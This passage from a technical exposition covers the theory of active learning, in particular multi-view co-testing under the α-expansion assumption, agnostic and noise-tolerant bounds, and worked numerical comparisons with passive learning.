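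Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, note that the circle argument works for points on any convex curve, and describe a general test by Hanneke and Liu Yang called the star number. It is the largest number of points for which the class contains one labeling and, for each point, another labeling that differs from the first only at that point. Thresholds have a star number of 2. With one point on each side of the threshold, moving it just past either point changes only that point's label. For lines in the plane the star number is infinite, because a circle can hold any number of points. In the realizable case, if the data may follow any distribution, selecting questions from a pool takes on the order of log(1/ε) labels when the star number is finite and at least on the order of 1/ε when it is infinite. A finite star number may still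 be too large to help. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) finds a clear advantage over passive learning when the number is far below d/ε.

Decision trees, which are among the base learners used with co-testing, have a similar problem. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) proves that without extra assumptions, the trees' disagreement coefficient has no useful bound and the exponential saving in labels disappears.

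A program can avoid the difficulty on the circle if it may invent its own examples. A line that cuts off a tiny arc has half the plane on its far side, so points far outside the circle are often positive. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) describes the same trick for data with a bell-shaped distribution, where the program can quickly find the rare class by asking about points very far from the center. Wang and Dughmi report that with such questions, lines in the plane need only on the order of log(1/ε) labels. But invented examples may make no sense to the person who labels them, as happened with the handwriting images. A second view gives the program another source of information while letting it keep asking about real examples.

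### When no hypothesis is perfect

CAL's guarantee fails as soon as one answer is wrong. Suppose the correct threshold is 0.5 and a person mistakenly gives 0.3 the label 1. CAL removes every threshold above 0.3, including the correct one. The remaining hypotheses all label the numbers from 0.3 to 0.5 incorrectly, and CAL never asks about those numbers. Its region of agreement now contains errors, as co-testing's can.

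Agnostic active learning doesn't assume that some hypothesis is perfect. It aims for an error rate within ε of η, the error rate of the best hypothesis in the class. *Agnostic Active Learning* (Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford, 2006) presented A², the first active learning algorithm that works with any kind of noise. Like CAL, A² requests labels only for examples in the region where the remaining hypotheses disagree, but it doesn't remove a hypothesis for a single mistake. It has a person label a random sample from the region and calculates lower and upper bounds on each hypothesis's error rate there. It removes a hypothesis only if its lower bound is above another hypothesis's upper bound, which means that it is almost certainly worse. Once the region has shrunk by half, the algorithm starts again with a fresh sample from what is left.

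Balcan and colleagues proved that A² never needs many more labels than passive learning. For thresholds, it keeps the exponential saving as long as η is small enough compared with ε. With more noise, no active learner can keep that saving, because at least on the order of η²/ε² labels are necessary. This number arises, for example, when all the noise is in a region that contains about η of the examples. An overall difference of ε between two hypotheses is then a difference of ε/η within the region, and detecting a difference that small when the labels are nearly random takes about (η/ε)² labels.

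For almost two decades, the general upper bounds also included the disagreement coefficient, θ. *Multi-View Active Learning in the Non-Realizable Case* (Wang and Zhou, 2010) lists two of them, Hanneke's θ²η²/ε² for A² and θη²/ε² for a later algorithm by Dasgupta and colleagues. When θ is large, as on the circle, these bounds offered no improvement over passive learning. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (Price and Zhou, 2023) notes that the algorithms themselves were also known to be inefficient on some inputs.

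*Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) removed the coefficient from the leading term, which dominates the bound when ε is small. For every hypothesis class, the leading term is now smaller than passive learning's by a factor proportional to η. If the best hypothesis is wrong 5% of the time, active learning needs about one twentieth as many labels, up to a constant. *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) describes the result as optimal to first order and adapts its method, which separates out the regions that contribute most to the variance, to close a gap that had been open for about twenty years in the theory of passive learning from noisy labels.

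The result is general, but the reduction in labels is modest compared with binary search. Passive learning needs on the order of η/ε² labels and active learning η²/ε², so at a fixed noise rate, reducing ε tenfold takes about a hundred times as many labels with either method. The smaller terms can also matter. With η = 5% and ε = 1%, η²/ε² is 25, but 1/ε is 100, and Balcan and colleagues point out that lower bounds like Dasgupta's still apply in the agnostic setting.

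### How one answer can do more than halve

In a single view, no query is guaranteed to remove more than half of the version space. If a fraction F of the hypotheses label an example positive, a positive answer leaves F of them and a negative answer leaves 1 − F, and one of these is always at least half.

Two views can avoid this limit. In an extreme case described by Muslea and colleagues, one of 1,000 hypotheses in the first view labels an example positive, while 999 of 1,000 in the second do, so either answer leaves one view with a single hypothesis. Most of the information needed to narrow a view that far comes from somewhere other than the yes-or-no answer.

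There are 1,000,000 ways to pair a hypothesis from the first view with one from the second. If the views are compatible, the two true rules give this example the same label, so the program can rule out every pair that disagrees on it before asking anyone:

| Pairs of hypotheses | Number |
| --- | --- |
| All pairs | 1,000,000 |
| Pairs that disagree on the example | 998,002 |
| Pairs in which both label it positive | 999 |
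| Pairs in which both label it negative | 999 |

The person's answer then removes half of the 1,998 remaining pairs, as in binary search. The rest of the reduction comes from compatibility and the unlabeled example. After a positive answer, the one hypothesis left in the first view must be the true rule. It can label the whole pool, and the second view can learn from those labels without more human answers.

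This works only if most hypotheses in one view label the example positive and most in the other label it negative. If only one of the 1,000 hypotheses in each view labeled it positive, a positive answer would leave a single hypothesis in each view. But 998,001 of the 998,002 pairs that agree on the example label it negative, and a negative answer would remove just one hypothesis from each view. If the hypotheses are evenly split in both views, either answer leaves 500 in each, as in ordinary halving.

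Co-testing doesn't count hypotheses, but it can still find examples like the one in the extreme case. If each view's classifier were chosen at random from its version space, the two would disagree on that example 99.8% of the time, compared with half the time on an evenly split one. A disagreement alone isn't enough to distinguish the two kinds of example. The aggressive rule is meant to distinguish them by using each classifier's confidence as a rough substitute for the share of hypotheses that agree with it.

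A wrong answer would remove the true rule from one view and leave a single false hypothesis in the other. Even if every answer were correct, the extreme case doesn't show how often such examples occur, so a general bound on the number of labels requires an assumption about how much the views disagree.

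## Why can querying disagreements save exponentially many labels?

In 2008, Wang and Zhou proposed an assumption of this kind, called α-expansion. They proved that under it, multi-view active learning needs only about log(1/ε) labels, up to smaller factors. The result holds for any hypothesis class with a finite VC dimension and doesn't require the data to follow a particular distribution. The proof also relies on a second assumption that is harder to justify, about what happens when the classifiers are retrained.

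### How often both views are wrong

The theorem covers two classes and two strong, compatible views, and it assumes that every answer is correct. At any stage, let a be the share of examples that both classifiers get right, d the share that exactly one gets right, and b the share that both get wrong, so a + d + b = 1. Because there are only two classes, d is also the share of contention points.

The data are α-expanding if there is a positive number α such that every pair of hypotheses, one from each view, satisfies

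d ≥ α · min(a, b).

Once each classifier is right on more than half of the examples, b is smaller than a, and the condition becomes b ≤ d/α. Shared errors are then at most as common as contention points if α = 1, and at most ten times as common if α = 0.1.

This table shows three invented cases in which each classifier is wrong on 10% of the examples:

| Errors in the two views | Both right (a) | Exactly one right (d) | Both wrong (b) | d/b |
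| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identical | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0 |
| Mostly the same | 88% | 4% | 8% | 0.5 |
| Independent | 81% | 18% | 1% | 18 |

Identical views always violate the condition. If x₁ and x₂ are the same, any rule that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong can be used for both. The two rules then never disagree, so d is zero while b equals the rule's error rate, which no positive α allows. This is true even if the learner produces different rules for the two views, because the condition must hold for every pair of rules.

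Views that are independent given the label do much better. If the classifiers misclassify fractions m₁ and m₂ of a class, both are wrong on a fraction m₁m₂ of it, and exactly one is wrong on m₁ + m₂ − 2m₁m₂. The second fraction is at least as large as the first whenever neither classifier misclassifies more than two thirds of the class. If that holds for both classes, the pair satisfies the condition with α = 1.

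Taken literally, the definition excludes many ordinary tasks, because most hypothesis classes contain a rule that labels everything negative. If 22% of the examples are positive and both views use that rule, then a = 78%, b = 22% and d = 0. The proof still works because it applies the condition only to classifiers with an error of at most α/16. For α = 1, the always-negative rule exceeds this limit as long as more than 6.25% of the examples are positive. If the positive class is rarer, the rule falls within the limit and the theorem doesn't apply.

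The theorem is consistent with Dasgupta's lower bound for lines on a circle because a learner with two views still has to find a first positive example. The hard targets in that bound have a positive arc so small that the always-negative rule is almost perfect. If both views start with that rule, there are no contention points, and co-testing stops without finding the arc.

### An assumption borrowed from co-training

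Balcan, Blum and Yang introduced expansion in *Co-Training and Expansion* to explain why co-training works. Wang and Zhou (2017), in *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms*, describe it as the third in a series of successively weaker assumptions. Blum and Mitchell first required the views to be conditionally independent, and Steven Abney then showed that limited dependence between them was acceptable.

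Both earlier conditions imply that co-training can finish in a single round. Suppose the link classifier confidently recognizes a small set of faculty pages. Under conditional independence, the text of those pages is a random sample of the text of all faculty pages, so a text classifier that learns from them will recognize nearly all the others. Expansion guarantees only that the recognized set grows by some factor in each round, which is more realistic because co-training normally runs for many rounds.

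Balcan and colleagues defined expansion over positive examples only. In their analysis, a classifier either confidently labels an example positive or abstains, and its confident labels are never wrong. Their version of d is the share of positive examples that only one classifier recognizes, and their versions of a and b are the shares that both and neither recognize, respectively. This requires a base learner that can learn from positive examples alone. Some learners can, such as one that draws the smallest rectangle around the positive training examples, but for many types of concept no such learner exists.

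Wang and Zhou replaced "confident that the example is positive" with "right about the example", and extended the definition to all examples. This allows for classifiers that produce both false positives and false negatives. Co-training can run without further help because the program can measure where a classifier is confident. Under the new definition, the program can't determine where a classifier is right, so a person has to say which view is right at each contention point.

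Balcan and colleagues argue that expansion is close to necessary for co-training. If the two recognized sets don't expand, one view may not be able to help the other on any example. They add that a few pairs of hypotheses could violate the condition without causing trouble, provided the algorithm is unlikely to encounter them.

Expansion has also proved useful with a single view. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (2020) applies it to neural networks that learn from an earlier model's predictions. The paper assumes that every small set of examples within a class has a neighborhood larger than the set itself. This condition covers only small sets within one class, so it doesn't exclude a rule that gets a whole class wrong.

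### What Theorem 1 promises

The algorithm in the theorem is co-testing with the naive rule, run in batches. A person labels m random examples at the start and m random contention points in each of s rounds, and each classifier has to fit all the labels so far. The final classifier outputs the views' shared label where they agree and guesses at random where they disagree, so its error is b + d/2.

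Let V be the larger of the two views' VC dimensions, ε the target error, and δ the acceptable chance of failure. Theorem 1 uses these values:

C = (α/4 + 1/α) / (1 + 1/α)

s = log(α/(8ε)) / log(1/C), rounded up

m = (16/α) · (4V log(16/α) + 2 log(8(s + 1)/δ))

If the data are α-expanding and the retraining assumption holds, the output classifier has error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The program uses s + 1 batches of m labels each, where m barely depends on ε and s grows as log(1/ε).

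Each round multiplies the error by C, which is 0.625 for α = 1 and about 0.91 for α = 0.1, so the error shrinks more slowly when expansion is weaker. For small α, the number of rounds and the batch size each grow roughly as 1/α, so the total number of labels grows roughly as 1/α².

### Why the errors shrink

The proof tracks u = d + b, the share of examples that at least one view gets wrong. The output classifier's error is at most u, so it is enough to get u below ε.

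The first batch is a random sample of all the examples. By a standard result on passive learning, m random labels are enough that, with high probability, every hypothesis that fits them has an error of at most α/16. At most a fraction α/8 of the examples are then misclassified in at least one view. We can take α to be at most 1, so both classifiers are right on at least seven eighths of the examples, and the bound b ≤ d/α applies from the start.

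In each later round, the proof takes the three groups as they were before retraining and asks how many examples the new classifiers could get wrong:

1. **Contention points.** The new labels are a random sample of this group, so the standard result applies within it. Each new classifier is wrong on at most α/16 of the group, and at least one is wrong on at most α/8 of it. That is at most (α/8)d of all examples.
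2. **Examples that both classifiers had right.** The person labeled none of these in this round. The retraining assumption limits the new mistakes among them to (α/8)d of all examples.
3. **Shared errors.** The proof allows for the possibility that retraining fixes none of them, so they contribute up to b.

Adding these up gives

new u ≤ (α/4)d + b.

The old value was d + b, so the round has removed at least a fraction 1 − α/4 of the contention points' contribution, but it may not have reduced the shared errors' contribution at all. The guaranteed improvement is smallest when b is as large as possible relative to d. Expansion limits b to d/α, and when b equals d/α, the ratio of the new value to the old is exactly C, which is below 1. After s rounds, u is at most (α/8)Cˢ, and the formula for s makes this no larger than ε.

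Each batch has a small chance of being unrepresentative. With more rounds, batches must be slightly larger to keep the combined chance below δ, which is why s appears in the formula for m. The larger batches add a factor of log log(1/ε) to the total.

Suppose α = 1, with a = 90%, d = 6% and b = 4%. After one round, u is at most 6%/4 + 4% = 5.5%, down from 10%. This bound counts all the old shared errors as still wrong. But the new pair of classifiers must also satisfy the expansion condition, so its shared errors can't outnumber its contention points and are at most half of 5.5%, or 2.75% of the examples. Some of the original 4% must therefore have become contention points or correct predictions, even though the person didn't label any of them.

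### How a shared error becomes visible

Balcan and colleagues illustrate how this can happen. In each view, the examples fall into clusters of equal size. Every cluster contains only one class, and the learner gives the whole cluster the same label. The examples in each cluster in one view are spread over three clusters in the other.

Suppose the view 1 classifier labels a whole cluster wrongly, and the cluster's examples are spread evenly over three clusters in view 2, one labeled correctly and two labeled wrongly. A third of the examples are then contention points, and the rest are shared errors. When a person labels one of the contention points, the view 1 classifier corrects its entire cluster. The shared errors are now right in view 1 and wrong in view 2, so they become contention points too. Labeling one example from each of the two wrong view 2 clusters corrects those clusters, and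 may expose further errors in the view 1 clusters that share examples with them.

Corrections therefore spread along links from clusters that are already right to clusters that are still wrong. They stop at a group of wrong clusters that link only to each other, because no example in such a group is a contention point. Expansion rules out these closed groups by requiring every group of wrong clusters to have enough links to the outside. Balcan and colleagues connect this to expander graphs, in which dividing the graph in two always cuts many links relative to the number of clusters in the smaller part. A random graph with three links per cluster has this property with high probability.

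Because the views are compatible, positive clusters are linked only to other positive clusters. If both views misclassify every positive cluster, the positive class is a closed group. This is the case of the always-negative rule, where only a random label from the first batch can start the corrections.

The clusters also show that a second view can help find a small region of errors that may be very hard to find in a single view. If the region's examples are spread over several regions of the other view, and the other classifier labels some of them correctly, the two classifiers disagree on those examples, which makes them contention points.

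### The assumption about retraining

In the proof, retraining must not spoil too many predictions that were right in both views. Wang and Zhou state this as Equation 2 of the 2008 paper. Among the examples that both classifiers had right, each new classifier may be wrong on a fraction of at most

αd / (16a).

That is αd/16 of all examples per classifier. Wang and Zhou say that the constant 16 can be relaxed until the fraction is close to αd/(2a), though progress is then slower. In their 2010 paper, they call the assumption the non-degradation condition and state it slightly differently, requiring that retraining not increase either classifier's error in the agreement region.

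The 2008 argument for improvement is that the labels contain no noise, their number only grows, and learners improve with more data. But a guarantee of improvement normally requires the new labels to come from the same distribution as the test examples. Contention points come from a small and unusual part of the data, so a classifier can fit every one of them and get worse elsewhere.

The staff example, in which faculty earn more than $65,000, shows how a correct label can make a classifier worse. Suppose the closest labeled salaries from different classes are $60,000 and $72,000, so the salary classifier's threshold is halfway between them at $66,000. The next contention point is a person who earns $64,000, whom the salary classifier correctly labels non-faculty and the office classifier labels faculty. Adding the correct label makes the closest salaries $64,000 and $72,000, which raises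 the threshold to $68,000. The salary classifier now mislabels faculty who earn between $66,000 and $68,000, whom it labeled correctly before. If the office classifier gets them right, they become contention points, and a later label can correct the mistake. If it gets them wrong too, they become shared errors.

The assumption also becomes stricter as learning proceeds, because the share of predictions that a new classifier may spoil falls in proportion as d shrinks. With α = 1 and d = 0.1%, each new classifier may spoil at most one prediction in 16,000. The random labels in the first batch guarantee only that a classifier is wrong on at most one example in 16. Labels from contention points can't tighten this guarantee enough, because they come from outside the region where it has to hold.

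More random labels from the agreement region would close the gap. However, ensuring an error rate of about αd/16 there takes at least on the order of 1/(αd) labels. As d falls toward ε, that approaches 1/ε, which is what passive learning needs anyway. The 2010 paper, which deals mainly with noisy labels, acknowledges that the condition may fail and gives a version of the algorithm that doesn't need it. In each round, a person also labels random examples outside the contention set, and the number of these examples roughly doubles from one round to the next. Wang and Zhou put the total on the order of 1/ε. The exponential saving in Theorem 1 thus depends on the assumption that error in the agreement region stays low enough without these extra labels.

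This is reasonable in some settings. Wang and Zhou use the clusters as an example, because a label there affects only its own cluster. It is less certain for a learner such as a neural network, where one new example can change predictions throughout the data.

CAL doesn't need the assumption, because retraining can't change any prediction outside its region of uncertainty. Co-testing can't get the same guarantee by recording the labels on which its two classifiers agree, because some of those labels are wrong and training on them would make the errors permanent.

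### The bound in numbers

To compare the theorem with passive learning, take V = 10 and δ = 0.05. The standard result used in the proof also gives an upper bound for a passive learner with one view:

(1/ε) · (4V log(1/ε) + 2 log(2/δ)).

With natural logarithms, the bounds on the number of labels are:

| Target error ε | Passive learning | Theorem 1, α = 1 | Theorem 1, α = 0.5 | Theorem 1, α = 0.1 |
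| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 19,000 | 14,000 | 34,000 | 138,000 |
| 0.001 | 284,000 | 24,000 | 64,000 | 1,020,000 |
| 0.0001 | 3,760,000 | 34,000 | 99,000 | 1,910,000 |

For α = 1, reducing the error from 1% to 0.1% adds about 10,000 labels to the multi-view bound and about 265,000 to the passive one. The multi-view bound rises from seven batches of about 2,000 labels to twelve. At 1% error, though, the multi-view bound is only about a quarter lower than the passive one.

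With weaker expansion, the multi-view bound is lower than the passive one only at very low error rates. For α = 0.5, it is higher at 1% error and lower at 0.1%. For α = 0.1, each round removes only about 9% of the remaining errors and takes about 35,000 labels. The multi-view bound is still more than three times the passive bound at 0.1% error and falls below it between 0.1% and 0.01%.

These figures are upper bounds. Both methods may need far fewer labels, and the ratio between the true numbers may be different. For a threshold on a line (V = 1), the passive formula gives about 2,600 labels at ε = 0.01, while the direct calculation gave about 300. Even the smallest multi-view figure in the table is more than ten times the number of pages in Blum and Mitchell's course data set, so we can't use the theorem to estimate how many labels co-testing needs on a collection of that size. The theorem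 describes how the number of labels grows as the target error shrinks.

The table also leaves out the number of unlabeled examples needed. In the last round for α = 1 and ε = 0.001, contention points make up at most about 0.11% of the examples, so finding 2,000 of them means running both classifiers on at least 1.8 million examples. As with binary search, the number of labels grows slowly as ε shrinks, while the number of unlabeled examples grows as 1/ε.

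### When the data don't expand

Wang and Zhou also give a result for data that are not α-expanding. The ratio d/b can then fall toward zero, meaning contention points run out while shared errors remain. The algorithm therefore stops when the share of contention points drops below a chosen level ε_c.

Write b₀ and d₀ for the shares of shared errors and contention points after the first batch, and b₁ for the share of shared errors at the end. Let γ = b₀ − b₁ be the reduction in shared errors. Theorem 2 states that the output classifier's error falls by more than

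γ + ½(d₀ − ε_c).

This follows because the error is b + d/2. Suppose the views start with contention points at d₀ = 12% and shared errors at b₀ = 8%, for an error of 14%, and the algorithm stops once contention points fall below 1%. If shared errors drop to 5%, then γ is 3 percentage points, the error falls by more than 8.5 points, and the final error is below 5.5%. If shared errors stay at 8%, then γ is zero and the final error can approach 8.5%, nearly all of it where the views agree.

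The program can measure d₀ without any labels by counting contention points, and the user chooses ε_c. Calculating γ requires labeling some examples on which the views agree. Theorem 2 therefore describes where an improvement would come from, but it doesn't guarantee how accurate the final classifier will be. It also puts no lower limit on γ, which is negative if retraining creates new shared errors faster than it removes old ones.

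### Disagreement as a measure of error

Expansion links shared errors to contention points through a constant, α, that is normally unknown. *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, by Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, gives the bound mentioned earlier, in which the disagreement rate limits each classifier's error. This bound doesn't use α, but it requires the views to be independent given the label.

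The simplest version takes one line of algebra. Suppose that within a class the classifiers are wrong on fractions m₁ and m₂ of the examples. Because the views are independent within the class, the classifiers disagree on

m₁(1 − m₂) + m₂(1 − m₁) = m₁ + m₂(1 − 2m₁)

of it. If m₁ is at most one half, the last term can't be negative, so the disagreement is at least m₁. By the same argument it is at least m₂ if m₂ is at most one half. Two classifiers that are each wrong 10% of the time, for example, disagree on 18% of the examples.

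Dasgupta and colleagues explain the result by noting that when the views are conditionally independent given the label, the only information they share is about the label. If two classifiers that see different views agree, and their answers vary from one example to the next, those answers must contain some information about the label.

The full theorem covers any number of classes and classifiers that may abstain. Among the examples that the first classifier classifies and the second puts in a given class, let q be the share that the first puts in a different class. With a very large unlabeled sample, the first classifier's error rate on the matching true class, among the examples it classifies, is at most q/(1 − 2q). That is 5.6% for q = 5% and 12.5% for q = 10%. The bound grows quickly after that, and there is no bound at q = 50%. Smaller samples add a margin for chance, which is larger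 for more complicated classifiers.

Unlabeled data can't show which class is positive and which is negative, because two classifiers that both swap the classes agree just as often as two correct ones. The theorem therefore guarantees a match with the true classes only up to renaming, and a small number of labels is enough to determine the names. The theorem also requires the condition on q to hold for every class. This excludes two classifiers that always predict "negative", which never disagree even though they don't distinguish the classes.

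Under expansion, disagreement also limits error, but less tightly. Once both classifiers are mostly right, the rate b at which both are wrong is at most d/α, where d is the disagreement rate, so each classifier's error is at most d(1 + 1/α). Suppose the two views disagree on 1% of the examples. If their errors are independent and equally frequent, each classifier is wrong on about 0.5%, and both are wrong on about 0.003%. With expansion at α = 0.1, both could be wrong on as many as 10%. The disagreement rate is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires labels for examples on which the classifiers agree.

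## Does the saving survive noisy labels?

The 2008 theorem assumes that every label is correct, but in practice people make mistakes, and some examples have no clear label. The theory describes both with φ(x), the probability that example x gets the label 1. The best possible classifier predicts 1 wherever φ(x) is at least one half, and it still makes mistakes. From here on, the target ε therefore refers to excess error, which is a classifier's error rate minus that of the best classifier.

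### How much of the data is close to a coin flip?

A label is least informative when φ(x) is near one half. The Tsybakov noise condition, named after the statistician Alexandre Tsybakov, limits how many examples are like this:

Pr( |φ(x) − ½| ≤ t ) ≤ C₀ · t^λ for every t between 0 and ½.

A larger exponent λ means fewer points whose labels are nearly coin flips. The noise is bounded if φ(x) always stays at least some minimum distance from one half, which corresponds to λ = ∞. It is unbounded if λ is finite, so that φ(x) can come arbitrarily close to one half.

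If the examples are numbers between 0 and 1 and the best threshold is 0.5, then under bounded noise the probability φ(x) of the label 1 might be 0.2 everywhere below the threshold and 0.8 everywhere above it. A fifth of the answers are wrong, but a number beside the threshold is as informative as any other. Under unbounded noise, φ(x) might equal x, so 0.9 gets the label 1 90% of the time and 0.51 gets it 51% of the time. The share of numbers with φ(x) within t of one half is 2t, so λ = 1 and C₀ = 2. In *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, Castro and Nowak consider this gradual kind of noise the most likely in practice, because random errors in measuring the features smooth out any jump in φ(x).

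### What one view can achieve

Binary search can be adapted to bounded noise. Castro and Nowak describe a version that keeps a probability for every possible threshold instead of discarding half of them after each answer. The program asks for the label at the median. In the example with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, an answer of 1 multiplies the probability of every threshold at or below the median by 1.6, and of every threshold above it by 0.4. The program then asks about the new median, and later answers can outweigh a wrong one. For a variant that asks only about points on a grid, the expected excess error after n labels is at most √2 · exp(−nc²/2), where c is the minimum distance between φ(x) and one half. With c = 0.3, this bound falls to 1% after about 110 labels and 0.1% after about 160.

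Unbounded noise is different. When φ(x) = x, a threshold that is off by δ has an excess error ε of only δ², because the labels it gets wrong are nearly coin flips. But locating the threshold to within δ requires distinguishing probabilities of about ½ + δ from ½ − δ, which takes on the order of 1/δ² = 1/ε labels.

Castro and Nowak proved that no learner with one view can avoid needing this many labels in the worst case, even if it can ask for the label of any number. In terms of λ, their lower bound is on the order of 1/ε^(2/(1+λ)) labels, compared with 1/ε^((2+λ)/(1+λ)) for passive learning. The table omits constants and all logarithmic factors except the main one.

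| λ | Active learning, one view | Passive learning | Active, ε = 0.001 | Passive, ε = 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ∞ (bounded) | log₂(1/ε) | 1/ε | 10 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1/ε^0.5 | 1/ε^1.25 | 32 | 5,600 |
| 1 | 1/ε | 1/ε^1.5 | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| 1/3 | 1/ε^1.5 | 1/ε^1.75 | 32,000 | 178,000 |
| Near 0 | 1/ε² | 1/ε² | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Active learning still helps at every λ above zero, but the saving is no longer exponential. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* extends the advantage over passive learning to every hypothesis class with a finite VC dimension. It also finds that under heavy noise all classes with the same VC dimension need about the same number of labels, so gaps like the one between thresholds and lines on a circle mostly disappear. *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (2015) gives an algorithm that matches Castro and Nowak's rates when the disagreement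 coefficient is bounded.

The saving depends on the exact form of the noise condition. *Nuances in Margin Conditions Determine Gains in Active Learning* (Kpotufe, Yuan and Zhao, 2021) studies a common version that allows more than one best classifier, which happens when some examples are equally likely to have either label. Under that version, no active learner can improve on passive learning's rate. The condition above allows only one best classifier, because its bound on the share of such examples falls to zero as t shrinks.

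*Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention* (2021) proved that exponential savings return if the classifier may decline to answer. Declining carries a slightly smaller penalty than a random guess, so the learner doesn't need to work out which label is more likely when the two are almost equally likely. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) added an algorithm that achieves this with a practical amount of computation.

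### The theorem for two views

In their 2010 paper, Wang and Zhou still require the classifier to always answer, but they add a second view. They assume that the best classifiers in the two views give every example the same label, that each of these classifiers belongs to its view's hypothesis class, and that the Tsybakov condition holds in both views. They also assume α-expansion and the non-degradation condition. A shared error now means that both classifiers disagree with the best classifier's label, regardless of the label a person gave.

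The algorithm is nearly the same as the 2008 one, but each classifier now minimizes its mistakes on the labels instead of fitting them all. Wang and Zhou conclude that about log(1/ε) labels are enough, up to smaller factors, for any λ above zero.

### Why the lower bound doesn't rule this out

In Castro and Nowak's setting, the unlabeled numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 regardless of where the threshold is, so they carry no information about its position. The learner has to locate the threshold from noisy labels alone.

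Two views can reveal the boundary without labels. Suppose each example is a pair of numbers that are either both above their thresholds or both below them. Plotted on a square, the examples fill two rectangles that touch at one corner, whose coordinates are the two thresholds. A few labels for examples far from the boundary are then enough to determine which rectangle is positive.

The same reasoning works in general. A fixed number of labels can make both classifiers mostly right, and a program could then search among similar hypotheses for the pair that disagrees least on unlabeled data. The two best classifiers never disagree, so with enough unlabeled examples the search can make the disagreement rate d arbitrarily small. Under expansion, each classifier's error is at most d(1 + 1/α), so the number of labels wouldn't depend on ε. The search might take far too much computation, but co-regularization,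 a practical method that Wang and Zhou (2017) describe, does something similar by minimizing mistakes on labeled data and disagreement on unlabeled data together.

The saving does not contradict the lower bound, because the two-view assumptions exclude the cases the bound depends on. The assumptions are also strong enough that the learner can rely mostly on unlabeled data.

It is less clear whether the 2010 algorithm itself achieves the saving, because it learns from labels on contention points, which may be noisier than average. Suppose that φ(x) = x in one view and the contention points are the numbers within 0.01 of the threshold. The more likely label at any of these points then has a probability of at most 0.51. The proof establishes the Tsybakov condition inside the contention set only with C₀ divided by the share of contention points, which raises it from 2 to 100 in this example.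 The proof then assumes that one fixed C₀ works in every round. Without that assumption, the number of labels per round could grow as 1/d² when λ = 1, and the exponential saving would disappear.

The theorem therefore requires that contention points not cluster where labels are least reliable. For thresholds they normally do, since a nearly correct threshold misclassifies only numbers close to the true threshold.

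### What heavier noise costs per round

Even with a fixed C₀, noise strongly affects the size of each batch:

m = (256^k · C / C₁²) · (V + log(16(s + 1)/δ))

k = (1 + λ)/λ

C₁ = 2 · C₀^(−1/λ) · λ · (λ + 1)^(−k)

C is an unspecified constant from a standard result on learning with noise. As before, V is the VC dimension, s is the number of rounds and δ is the chance of failure.

The factor 256^k arises because the proof requires each new classifier to differ from the best one on at most 1/16 of the examples in the group that the batch came from. Under the noise condition, a classifier that differs on a fraction D has an excess error of at least C₁ · D^k. To guarantee D ≤ 1/16, the learner has to get the excess error below C₁/16^k, and the standard result requires a number of labels proportional to 1/(excess error)². When φ(x) = x, k = 2 and C₁ = 1/4, so the excess error has to be below 1/1,024,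 which adds a factor of about a million to the number of labels.

The next table shows how this factor grows. It uses the smallest value that C₀ can take, 2^λ, which follows from setting t = ½ in the noise condition.

| λ | k | 256^k / C₁² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ∞ | 1 | 256 |
| 3 | 4/3 | 7,300 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.05 million |
| 1/2 | 3 | 764 million |
| 1/3 | 4 | 386 billion |

These numbers don't depend on ε, so the total still grows as log(1/ε). They are upper bounds that a tighter proof could lower. But for λ = 1, the factor for one batch is about a million, while the one-view rate of 1/ε reaches a million only when ε falls to one in a million.

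### Why the algorithm outputs two classifiers

The 2008 algorithm guesses at random where the views disagree. The 2010 version instead produces two classifiers, h₊ and h₋. Both use the views' shared prediction where the views agree, but on contention points, where the views disagree, h₊ predicts 0 and h₋ predicts 1. The proof shows that in each round at least one of them moves closer to the best classifier, but which one depends on the unknown labels of the contention points. The theorem therefore guarantees only that at least one of the two ends up with an error rate within ε of the best.

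To choose between h₊ and h₋, Wang and Zhou introduce the β-condition, which requires the shares of positive and negative labels among the final contention points to differ by at least β. A person labels 2 log(4/δ)/β² random contention points, and the program picks h₋ if most are positive and h₊ if most are negative. For δ = 0.05, that takes about 220 labels if the split is 60 to 40 (β = 0.2) and 35 if it is 75 to 25. The number of labels doesn't depend on ε. If the shares differ by only about ε, h₊ and h₋ have nearly equal error rates, so either is acceptable.

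Choosing between h₊ and h₋ may be unnecessary. Where the views agree, both classifiers give the shared label, and where the views disagree, exactly one of them departs from the best classifier. Their combined rate of departures is therefore d + 2b, where b is the share of shared errors. When the proof's bounds for the two classifiers are added, the terms that depend on the unknown labels cancel, so this total is at most d/4 + 2b after one more round. With b ≤ d/α, each round multiplies the total by at most (α + 8)/(4α + 8), which is three quarters for α = 1. Once the total is below ε, both classifiers are good enough. For α = 1 and ε = 0.1%, this takes 17 rounds instead of the theorem's 131.

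### When the views have different best classifiers

With noisy or incomplete features, the best rule for a page's text and the best rule for its links may label some pages differently. Wang and Zhou therefore compare the learner with a combined rule that predicts 1 only if both best rules do. Under a matching version of expansion, about log(1/ε) labels bring the learner's error rate within ε of the combined rule's. Wang and Zhou expect the combined rule to have a higher error rate than either view's own best rule.

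The learner also comes within ε of each view's best rule if the two best rules disagree on at most ε/2 of the examples. If they disagree on 2% of pages, this result applies only when ε is at least 4%, so the exponential saving stops at a fixed level of accuracy.

### When retraining does no harm

All these results assume the non-degradation condition. Wang and Zhou consider it evident that the condition holds in the earlier cluster example, where a new label affects only its own cluster.

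With noise, the learner labels each cluster by majority vote, so the condition also requires enough labels in each cluster. Suppose 70% of a cluster's labels are positive and the learner has seen two, both positive. If the next three are negative, the majority flips and the learner mislabels the entire cluster, including the part in the agreement region. Larger batches make this unlikely. The example also avoids the hardest kind of noise, as long as the number of clusters is fixed and each has a clear majority. The learner then never has to decide individual points whose labels are almost equally likely to be positive or negative.

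### Labeling examples that nobody disputes

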